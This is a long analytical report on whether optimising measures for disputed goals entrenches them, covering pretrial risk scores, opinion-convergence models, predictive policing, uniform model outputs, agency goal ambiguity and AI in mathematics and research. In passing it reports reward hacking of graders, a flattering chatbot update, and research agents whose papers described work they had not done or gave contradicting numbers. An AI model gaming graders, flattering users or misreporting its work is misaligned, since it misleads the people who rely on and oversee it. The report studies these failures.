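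Kentucky switched to the PSA in 2013. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which paid for the PSA's development, soon announced a success. Its *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that crime by people on pretrial release had fallen by close to 15 per cent while courts were releasing more people. But comparing one period with another cannot show that the PSA caused either change.

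Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The officials who decide on bail saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that this changed some decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, for example, 45 per cent were released without cash bail when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when they did not. But the rate of new crime was almost the same in the two halves of the trial, at 28 and 27 per cent, and the PSA had no significant effect on violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

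Griffin and colleagues' best guesses are that the PSA was bad at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones in Dane County, and that bail itself did little. They estimate that requiring bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. Neither explanation involves a dispute about goals. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of interim data from the trial, found that seeing the PSA did not make decisions more accurate. Following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have made decisions worse, mainly by requiring bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

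A second trial, which Imai and colleagues ran in four Utah counties, shows how much the effect of a score depends on the judges who receive it:

| | Dane County | Utah counties |
|---|---|---|
| **PSA did not recommend release without bail** | 36% | 35% |
| **Judge did not release without bail, PSA hidden** | 25% | 82% |
| **Judge did not release without bail, PSA shown** | 26% | 76% |

The PSA's recommendations were about equally strict in Wisconsin and Utah. They were stricter than the officials in Wisconsin but much more lenient than the judges in Utah, where they led to more releases.

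Imai and colleagues then asked whether the Utah judges decided better with the PSA, and found that the answer depends on how one values the results. The more a person objects to requiring bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. For other values, judges did better without it or the result was unclear. Suppose one in twenty of the extra releases led to an arrest that bail would have prevented. Whether someone considers the PSA an improvement would then depend on whether they think requiring bail from twenty people is worse than one new arrest. A larger trial could measure the rate more precisely, but it could not determine which of the two is worse.

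### Judges without a score

Defenders of risk scores point out that a judge who works without one also applies a disputed standard. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers any method of assigning risk, including a judge's estimates, so replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not make the two kinds of equality compatible.

Violations would be harder to find if judges relied on private estimates, though, because those leave no record. ProPublica could check COMPAS because Broward County had recorded a risk score for every defendant. Unrecorded standards can also vary a great deal from judge to judge. *Judging Risk* describes a case in which a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the cash bail system in Harris County, Texas, violated due process because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

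There is also evidence that algorithms could decide better than judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and others, which Albright cites, simulated bail decisions in New York City. It estimated that an algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The study focused on missed court dates because judges in New York were legally supposed to consider only that risk. It therefore assumed a single agreed goal, and a judge who was also trying to prevent violence might look worse by this measure than by their own.

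The simulation also let the algorithm make the decisions, which no court in the trials did. In Dane County, the PSA would have done worse than the officials if it had replaced them. Some judges elsewhere also did better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which the better ones seemed to pick out relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

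The defenders have a good argument against assuming that judges are neutral, but a weaker one for any particular score. Albright's findings also complicate the claim that scores make standards more visible, because a published recommendation is easy to inspect but lets a judge pass some of the responsibility to whoever wrote it.

### Cut-offs moved, but the label stayed

Courts can revise a cut-off without rebuilding a score. In 2011, Kentucky's legislature changed the consequences of a low or moderate score while the predictions stayed the same, and places that use the PSA can rewrite their local rules to suit their values and resources. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia also came to follow the scores less over time, without any formal revision. None of this looks like lock-in, and if anything, judges' older habits were harder to change than the new rules.

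Studies of risk scores have long used arrests to measure reoffending. In a 2009 study of COMPAS, Northpointe counted a person as a reoffender after an arrest that led to fingerprinting and a charge. The Utah trial, published in 2026, still counted arrests and citations, even though researchers had warned for years that these are not the same as offences. Counting only violent arrests was meant to fix this, but Fogliato and colleagues showed that those records are uneven too. Arrests probably remain the measure because courts have arrest records for every defendant and nothing better to use. Courts would still lack better data if everyone agreed about bail.

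Imai and colleagues propose a more basic revision, a "triage score" that would estimate what each defendant would do under each decision. A conventional score gives the same high risk to someone whom bail would stop from reoffending and someone who would reoffend either way. The researchers have worked out the method but have not built such a score for any court. Before using one, a court would have to state how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a new arrest.

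## Does optimisation entrench one answer to a disputed question?

Courts still measure reoffending by arrests, and American states still test reading and mathematics every year, long after critics explained what these measures miss. Both may be cases of lock-in, but the term can also describe people's opinions growing more alike, or AI models all giving the same answer. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a country may keep a poor school test for decades while its citizens argue about it, and chatbots may all recommend the same novel without persuading people to read it.

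| | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stuck measure** | An institution keeps a measure despite good reason to change it | The people in charge know about the problem and have a workable alternative, but keep the measure |
| **Converging views** | People's opinions become more alike and harder to change | Opinions narrow more among people randomly assigned to use a system than among others, and new evidence moves them less |
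| **Uniform output** | Different models, or repeated runs of one model, give the same answer | Models' answers to a question vary less than people's answers to it |

Showing that optimisation entrenches one side of a dispute would require good evidence that one of these effects exists, grows with training, and is stronger on questions that people disagree about.

### Counting the same evidence twice

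*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how views could converge. Suppose 100 people and one AI estimate the height of a mountain. At every step, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and adds it to their earlier ones. They tell the AI their estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines all the estimates, but discounts each person's confidence by multiplying it by a trust level, λ₁. It announces the result, and each person combines this with their own measurements, multiplying the AI's confidence by their own trust level, λ₂.

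The mistake is that each person treats the AI's announcement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. They then report an estimate that includes the announcement, and the AI counts it again. On each round trip, the two trust levels shrink a person's confidence, but 100 people hear the result and all report it back. The weight of old evidence is therefore multiplied by

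100 × λ₁ × λ₂

If both trust levels are 0.08, this comes to 0.64, and after ten round trips the echo of a measurement has about 1 per cent of its original weight. If both are 0.12, it comes to 1.44, and the echo has 38 times its original weight after ten trips. The earliest measurements then dominate permanently, because their echoes keep growing while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to reach the true height if the product of the trust levels is 0.01 or less, and has no chance of settling on it if the product is higher.

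The group's error may be tiny, though. With trust levels of 0.12, it settles close to the average of its early measurements. If 100 people make independent errors, that average will usually be off by less than a tenth of one person's typical error. The larger danger is the group's growing certainty, which would prevent later measurements from correcting a mistake shared by the early ones.

A product of 0.01 may be harder to exceed than it looks, because Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows. For example, a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Tracking where evidence came from should weaken the loop too. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes language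 models trained to do this. In a simulated loop where people only repeated the AI's reports, the training reduced several measures of error by 65 to 91 per cent.

All this assumes that the question has a true answer, as the height of a mountain does. Qiu and colleagues suggest that where no objective truth exists, a population may converge on harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery, but their theorem doesn't cover that case. To extend it, someone would have to show that people treat others' values as evidence about what they should value. That is plausible for parents wondering what makes a good school lunch, but less so for taxpayers and kitchen staff with opposing interests.

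The extension would also need a standard other than truth for calling the outcome bad. Suppose 60 parents want no vegetarian lunches and 40 want only vegetarian ones. Under the same equations, all of them would move towards favouring a menu that is about 40 per cent vegetarian. Nobody wanted that menu at the start, but some people would call it a compromise.

### Simulated opinions and real conversations

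Qiu and colleagues simulated how opinions change on four disputed topics, including whether a falling population is good for future generations. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an expert who read everyone's opinions and gave them a summary. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions ended up close together near one end of the range.

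Double counting doesn't explain why opinions moved to an extreme. On one topic, the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions began in two camps with an average of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended near 0.9. A loop that only amplified the group's average would have left it near 0.5. The rest of the movement may have come from GPT-4.1-Nano's own leanings, since it played every part.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo.

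They also tested whether the trend in variety turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. It did at all three switches they could study, although other measures of variety gave mixed results for one switch. To rule out a change in who was using the site, they followed the most active 1 per cent of users. For this group, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not.

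Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different tasks. The measures also record which concepts people mention but not their opinions of those concepts, so a user who defends gun control could look the same as one who attacks it.

Experiments on creative work offer some evidence of convergence. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite controlled studies in which AI help improved individuals' writing or ideas but made them more alike. They add that nobody has studied the complete loop, in which the more uniform work becomes training data for the next model. They don't consider convergence inevitable, because it depends on how many companies supply the models, how far the models adapt to each user, and how often people act on the advice. The mix of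 people and machines may matter too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants revised one another's stories. Groups of only AI systems lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

An assistant that learns each user's values could instead keep people distinct from one another but tie them to their own past. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) represent a user's values, the assistant's picture of those values, and the values that currently work best in society as points in a space. At each step, the user's values move a fraction w of the way towards society's by learning from experience, and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture. The assistant's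 picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values. The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration.

If society's point moves at a constant speed v, the user ends up trailing it by

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

The lag increases when the assistant is more influential (higher α) and decreases when it updates its picture faster (higher λ). The following table uses the model's default values, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. The last row covers an extension in which society's norms also move 5 per cent of the way towards people's average values at each step.

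| | No influence from the assistant | Influence (α) of 0.1 | Influence (α) of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lag when norms move 0.002 per step** | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| **Steps for the remaining gap to halve, some time after a sudden change** | 14 | 32 | 89 |
| **Speed of change when norms also follow people, as a share of the outside pressure for change** | 50% | 33% | 14% |

Tomašev and colleagues call the effect in the last row "double stagnation", because people who are slow to change also slow down their institutions. They describe strongly influenced users as trapped after a sudden change. But their simulation ended 120 steps after the change, and the equations imply that users eventually catch up if norms then stay still. The assistant causes a long delay, which may still do harm if society keeps changing.

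Users would get little warning that they and the assistant had both fallen behind society, because in the model they stop using an assistant only when its picture of them looks wrong. With norms moving at 0.002 per step, the gap between user and assistant is 0.02 however influential the assistant is, and the user keeps relying on it more than 99 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant would hide even that small gap, making the trap harder to escape.

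Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant reduce its influence whenever the user falls behind. But that requires someone to know where society ought to be heading, which people often dispute. A conservative, for example, might describe the lag as stability. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they treat society's direction of change as the right one, and that holding on to old values could protect people if human rights were being eroded.

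The assistant in this model doesn't entrench one answer for everyone, either. When norms are stable, it has no lasting effect on what anyone values. Users become alike only if they strongly influence each other, or if the developer adds its own fixed values to every assistant. The second case comes closest to one party entrenching its answer, because a few companies could then pull millions of people in the same direction.

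### Patrols that generate their own data

A measure can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 model by Ensign and colleagues of a police department with one officer and two neighbourhoods. The model represents the neighbourhoods as red and blue balls in an urn. Every day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

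Suppose the officer would discover a crime on 10 per cent of days in the red neighbourhood and 8 per cent of days in the blue one. The red neighbourhood gains balls faster, so it gets more patrols, which discover more crimes and add more balls. In the long run almost every patrol goes there, although its crime rate is only a quarter higher. If the two rates were equal, early chance would determine how the department divided its patrols, and the division would persist. Crimes that residents report weaken this feedback loop because they don't depend on patrols, but they cannot remove it entirely.

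The department can fix this by dividing each discovery by the chance that it would have sent an officer to that neighbourhood, so that discoveries count for less where it patrols more often. Patrols then settle at 56 per cent for the red neighbourhood and 44 per cent for the blue one, in line with their crime rates. Without this correction, the loop would entrench a mistaken estimate even if everyone agreed about what the police should try to achieve.

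More detailed simulations also produce feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 simulation in which Chapman and colleagues scattered crimes at random, yet hotspots appeared after 48 simulated days. When they removed the feedback from patrols, no hotspots formed. In Semsar and colleagues' own 300-day simulation, which used crime records from Baltimore, feedback biased both predictive policing and the older practice of sending officers to past hotspots. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies of other cities.

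Evidence from real patrols is scarcer. A randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days when an algorithm chose the hotspots with days when human analysts did, and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. But as Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after years of feedback.

### Do AI models give the same answers?

Models' answers can become uniform before anyone's opinions change. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 language models and collected 50 responses to each prompt from every model. They scored the similarity of responses on a scale from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to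 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those responses answered different prompts and would have differed whoever wrote them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 per cent of all pairs answering the same prompt scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore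 comes from answering the same prompt, but scores above 0.8 were still about two to three times as common among all same-prompt pairs as among those with different ideas.

The two papers also differ on the best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, they saw two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models and found that 90 per cent used a river, 3 per cent used weaving, and the rest used many rarer metaphors. This refutes the claim of two clusters, but it makes the models look even more uniform. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

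Neither paper shows that people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Changing the prompt can make models repeat their most common answers less often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected or unclichéd metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the responses they could classify, though the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. They therefore reject Jiang and colleagues' original conclusion that developers need to change how they train models. That conclusion was based on the failure of one sampling method, which may not increase variety at all. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more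 cautious and presents training as one part of the solution.

People don't dispute which metaphors for time to use, and models also reduce variation where people agree on the goal. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) reports that AI agents seek out unusually written mathematical proofs and rewrite them in a more regular style.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Kirk and others found that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied than training on example answers does. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and others that RLHF shifted models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and away from those of older and religious people. That shift fits the idealised theory, in which training can turn a 53 per cent win rate into near-certainty. The finding shows that training can favour one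 group's answers, but not that those answers are hard to revise, since a developer can train the next model differently.

### Do critics protect a disputed measure?

Disagreement might even prevent lock-in, because critics of a disputed measure look for its faults and press for changes. A measure that everyone accepts may go unexamined for years, which would make it more likely to become entrenched.

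The institutional cases support only part of this. Facebook cut the points for angry faces and reshares within three years, but went on ranking posts by predicted engagement. Congress dropped the penalties of the No Child Left Behind Act after about fourteen years, but kept the annual reading and mathematics tests. Legislators and judges changed the consequences of a risk score, but arrests remained the measure of reoffending.

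Critics seem to have had more success in changing weights and penalties than in changing the data. Because people disagreed about the data too, this doesn't support the hypothesis. Clicks, test scores and arrests probably stayed in use because institutions already collect them cheaply and have no equally convenient replacement. Tomašev and colleagues summarise economists' general explanations for this kind of persistence. Brian Arthur showed that early chance events can fix the path a system takes, and Douglass North argued that the cost of changing institutions can keep inefficient ones in place.

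Agreement sometimes made revision easier. Hardly anyone defended rewarding angry-face reactions, and Facebook stopped doing it. It was less willing to make the wider change to reshares, where its interests conflicted with other people's.

Critics of a measure may also disagree about what should replace it. Suppose 40 per cent of parents want to keep a school test, 30 per cent want one that covers more subjects, and 30 per cent want no test. Most parents want a change, but neither change has majority support, so the test may survive because its opponents disagree. Dispute can increase the pressure to revise a measure while making it harder to choose a new one.

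A comparison of how long agreed and disputed measures last should start when someone has both a good reason to change the measure and a workable alternative. Counting the time before that would be misleading, since mathematicians may keep the same standard of proof for centuries because nobody has a good reason to change it.

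## Is disagreement the cause, or something that comes with it?

People disagree about what a social media feed should do. The feed also affects public life in ways that take months to appear, publishers adapt their posts to its ranking, and its owner earns money from attention. Any of these other factors could lead to a bad reward even if everyone wanted the same feed. To show that disagreement does harm by itself, researchers would need cases that differ in how much people disagree but in little else, and few of the well-known cases come close to that.

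### Five rival explanations

Each explanation implies that some remedies should work and others should not.

| Suspected cause | What should reduce the failure | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Disputed goal** | An agreement, or a separate reward for each group | A more accurate check of the same criterion |
| **Low measurability** | A more accurate check | Agreement about the goal |
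| **Delayed results** | Giving the reward only once the results are in | More raters making the same early judgement |
| **Strong optimisation pressure** | Stopping the training sooner | Swapping one flawed proxy for another |
| **People who game the measure** | Hiding the rule, or auditing for evasion | More data from the same people |
| **An owner who profits from the proxy** | Making the owner pay for the harm | Telling the owner that the proxy is inaccurate |

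Researchers have changed several of these conditions without changing what anybody wanted. A chatbot began to serve simulated shoppers better when Liang and colleagues delayed ratings until the shoppers could see what they had bought. The exploitation rate stopped climbing when Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weak grader with a strong one. With some flawed checks, quality rose before it fell, so stopping sooner would have avoided much of the damage. Texas high schools under the same rule helped or harmed weak pupils depending on how easily the schools could get around it. The evidence about owners, mainly from Facebook, is less direct.

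Disagreement can also cause a failure, at least in theory. In the RLHF example with a lukewarm majority, which was calculated rather than observed in real users, the error disappeared if all users had the same ratings.

Disagreement about a goal can also cause poor measurement. Parents who cannot agree on what a good lunch is may settle for weighing the leftovers, because they can at least agree on the weight. A study that compared only equally measurable goals would miss this part of the effect of disagreement, and could only test whether disagreement does any further harm.

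### The cases side by side

In the next table, measurability refers to the goal, not the proxy. The effect of a feed on its users, for example, is hard to measure even though clicks are easy to count. Ratings marked with an asterisk are judgements. The entries in the last column are also judgements, because few of the studies asked every affected group what it thought of the result.

| Case | Contestedness | Measurability | Pressure | Failure seen | Whose standard it fails |
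|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code rewarded by tests** | Low* | High* | High* | Wrong code passes | Everyone's |
| **Science answers, strong grader** | Low* | Medium* | High* | Slightly worse answers | Unclear |
| **Medical answers, strong grader** | Medium* | Medium* | High (about a million graded answers) | Long answers with more errors | Everyone's for the errors, some readers' for the length |
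| **Flattering ChatGPT update** | High* | Low* | Unknown | Flattery and bad advice | An identifiable group's |
| **Simulated sales pitches** | High* | Medium* | Low (about 2,000 messages) | Slightly more misleading claims | An identifiable group's |
| **Facebook's points for angry faces** | Low* | Medium* | High* | More misinformation | Nearly everyone's |
| **Facebook's boost for reshared posts** | High* | Medium* | High* | More misinformation | An identifiable group's |
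| **Texan schools near a high rating** | Medium* | Medium* | High* | Lower earnings for weak pupils | The average and an identifiable group's |
| **COMPAS** | High | Low* | Low | Unequal false alarms | An identifiable group's |
| **Health-care cost model** | Low | Medium* | Low | Too few Black patients selected | An identifiable group's |

COMPAS and the health-care model are similar enough to compare, since both make predictions from past records, use a flawed label, and do not learn from rewards. Both put Black people at a disadvantage, but people disputed only COMPAS's goal, so this kind of harm can occur without a dispute. A better measure of need could largely repair the health-care model, whereas even a perfect record of offences would leave COMPAS's two fairness standards in conflict wherever the groups' true rates of offending differed.

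Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the strong grader provide the closest match on measurability, since that grader agreed with the panel equally often in medicine and science. The trained model exploited the grader slightly less in medicine, but overall answer quality fell about three times as far there. If people disagree more about what makes a good medical answer, the larger drop in quality fits the claim that dispute makes rewards worse, but the exploitation rate does not. However, nobody measured disagreement in either subject, and the rubrics also differed.

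Facebook's formula included both angry-face reactions and reshares, which were equally easy to count. Both helped spread misinformation, but the company resisted only the wider change to reshares, the one that threatened to reduce activity. A conflict of interest seems to have affected the fix more than the original mistake.

These comparisons give little reason to think that agreement protects a reward from failure, and slightly more to think that a dispute makes a failure harder to correct. The two cases in each pair differ in several ways, so even the second conclusion is tentative.

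### Vague goals in government agencies

Research in public administration comes closer to a test across many fields, because US federal agencies do very different work under one government. In *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) developed four measures of how open an agency's goals are to interpretation.

| Kind of ambiguity | How Chun and Rainey measured it | Why it can be high without a dispute |
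|---|---|---|
| **Mission comprehension** | How hard the mission statement is to read | The agency writes badly |
| **Directive** | How many rules the agency has written, relative to the laws it administers | The subject is technical |
| **Evaluative** | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or count workload instead of results | The results are hard to measure |
| **Priority** | Number of strategic goals and performance targets | The agency has many duties |

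For the first measure they used the Gunning fog index, a standard readability formula:

fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A mission statement with 25 words per sentence and 20 per cent long words scores 18, meaning a reader would need roughly 18 years of schooling to understand it.

Chun and Rainey's *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (2005) found that agencies with more ambiguous goals tended to get worse performance ratings. The ratings came from a survey in which federal employees judged their agency's productivity, quality of work and customer service, among other things. The measures of ambiguity came from documents, so unhappy employees could not have produced the link by complaining about both goals and performance. But employees' opinions of their own agency are a limited measure of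 performance, especially where the public disagrees about what the agency should do.

Jung (2014), in *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs*, studied individual programmes using the grades the White House budget office gave them in the 2000s. Programmes with less specific goals again did worse. Part of this link was built into the grades, because a programme without targets or deadlines could hardly get credit for meeting them.

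Ambiguity is also different from dispute. People will argue about a rule to detain every defendant whose risk is above 28 per cent, even though the rule is clear. "Good lunches" is vague, but parents don't object to it until someone has to choose a menu. Evaluative ambiguity is close to low measurability, so its link with poor performance supports low measurability as the cause at least as well as it supports dispute.

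Dispute may sometimes cause ambiguity, since legislators who disagree can more easily pass a law with a vague purpose. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, treated the two separately and studied how attention from politically powerful outsiders affects the ambiguity of an agency's goals. Attention is not the same as dispute, however, because everyone may be watching an agency whose aims they share. Rainey and Jung (2015), in *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations*, reviewed both good and bad effects of ambiguity. One plausible benefit is that people with different aims can support the same agency. A numerical reward removes this option, because someone has to decide how many points each result earns.

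*Goal ambiguity and performance* (Meier, Favero and O'Toole, 2013) examines how far employees agree about their organisation's goals. Such consensus is close to the opposite of contestedness, but measuring it could still miss an important dispute. The officers in a drug squad may all agree with one another while the neighbourhood is divided about their work.

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified agencies by whether managers can observe what the staff do and whether they can observe what the work achieves. Disagreement was not one of his criteria. In a production agency, such as one that pays pensions, managers can observe both. In a procedural agency, such as a peacetime army, they can watch the drills but cannot tell whether the army would win a war. In a craft agency, such as a detective bureau, the staff work out of sight, but managers can see whether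 they solve the case. In a coping agency, such as a school, managers can observe neither very well.

Test-based accountability means running a coping agency as if it were a production agency, by treating the test score as the result. Wilson's scheme and Holmström and Milgrom's two-task model both imply that this will be difficult even in a town where every parent wants the same thing.

Wilson used a separate classification for political conflict, based on who bears a policy's burdens and who benefits. A better test of the effect of dispute would combine the two classifications, for example by comparing production agencies that face organised opponents with those that do not.

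### Famous cases are mostly failures

People know about COMPAS, the Texas miracle and Facebook's angry faces because something went wrong. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how often things go wrong, and relying on them can create a false link between disagreement and failure.

Suppose 500 organisations adopt rewards for disputed goals and 500 adopt rewards for agreed ones. In each group 50 rewards fail, so dispute has no effect on the failure rate. Outsiders hear about half the failures on disputed goals, because the losing side complains. They hear about only a tenth of the failures on agreed goals, because the organisation agrees that it made a mistake and quietly fixes it. The public record contains 25 failures on disputed goals and 5 on agreed ones. Someone relying on that record would think disputed goals accounted for 83 per cent of failures, when the true figure is 50 per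 cent.

Laboratory research has the opposite bias from news investigations, which more often concern disputed goals. A researcher who wants to prove that a model cheated needs a task with a known right answer, such as an arithmetic puzzle, so experiments on reward hacking often use goals that people agree on.

A study that followed every reward a group of organisations adopted, including the uneventful ones, would avoid both problems. Research on schools comes closest. Dee and Jacob compared states by when they introduced accountability, not by whether a scandal had occurred there, and their results are less alarming than the Texas test scores or the cheating in Chicago.

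### When optimisation brings out the dispute

Disagreement can also follow optimisation rather than cause its failures. Mathematics once had perhaps the most widely agreed success criterion of all: a proof must be valid. By the summer of 2026, AI systems could prove major results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies' race to solve such problems was harming the subject.

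The declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. The medallists argue that companies now rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or enough credit to earlier work, and that a flood of "true/false" statements could damage the field. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

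The medallists object that a valid proof is only part of what mathematicians want, not that the proofs are wrong. Their objection resembles Gallie's condition that changing circumstances can alter what counts as an achievement.

However, the disagreement is older than the AI systems. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), who also holds a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but rejected its ranking of the two aims. He describes a spectrum in which mathematicians at one end mainly want to solve problems and treat understanding as a means, while those at the other end want understanding and treat problems as a means. He had made this argument about 25 years earlier in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. He worries that the declaration implies that many mathematicians have the wrong temperament.

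Others also place the tension before the events of September. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites the earlier Fields medallist William Thurston, who held that mathematics aims at human understanding. Collas argues that the economics of the field had led people to mistake a by-product of mathematical work for its purpose long before anyone trained a model. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had called for action on AI in June. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in *Proofs and Prompts* that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. Nguyen sees AI as the next step after computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb.

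Optimisation seems to have turned a difference in temperament into a conflict. Suppose that mathematicians used to solve ten famous problems a decade, and each solution brought one important new idea. People at both ends of Gowers's spectrum would have wanted more of the same work. If AI systems then solve 100 problems a decade but produce only five ideas that people understand, those who care most about solving problems will see a tenfold improvement, while those who care most about understanding will see progress halved. Their values haven't changed, but solving more problems no longer brings more understanding.

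If this happens often, measures under heavy pressure will look more disputed than they did when they were chosen. A researcher who rates how disputed a measure is after it fails will then find a link between dispute and failure, even if dispute caused none of the failures. Researchers could avoid this error by asking people before training starts what they want, as long as the questions cover results that are still rare, such as a proof nobody understands.

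Besides the success criterion, the declaration covers plagiarism, credit and the training of students. Mathematicians could object on those grounds even if they agreed that solving problems was the main aim.

### Tasks with a checkable answer

AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They distinguish tasks by how easily someone can verify success, so their argument favours low measurability over disagreement as the explanation. Delay also matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in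 choosing a new research direction.

Kapoor and colleagues base their view partly on an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experiment took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave an AI agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' two papers, gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

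People disagree about what makes a good research paper, but that does not explain why the agents failed. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions to accept or reject, and about half the accepted papers would have failed a second review. The agents, however, had sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and those reviews included many of the criticisms that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction, and finished with more than half of their budget unspent. They had been told that their papers were poor by a standard that the human reviewers largely shared, so measurement was not the whole problem either.

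The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. A larger test left less room for such preferences by setting the conditions in advance. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists at US national laboratories to propose follow-up research and state what an acceptable paper had to contain. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these, 114 (84 per cent) failed an integrity check. Usually the paper described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and nobody who wants to learn something from a paper would defend either fault.

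A clear target doesn't guarantee success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. They measured success by the gain in performance. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Agents seem to struggle to find new ideas even when they can measure how well those ideas work.

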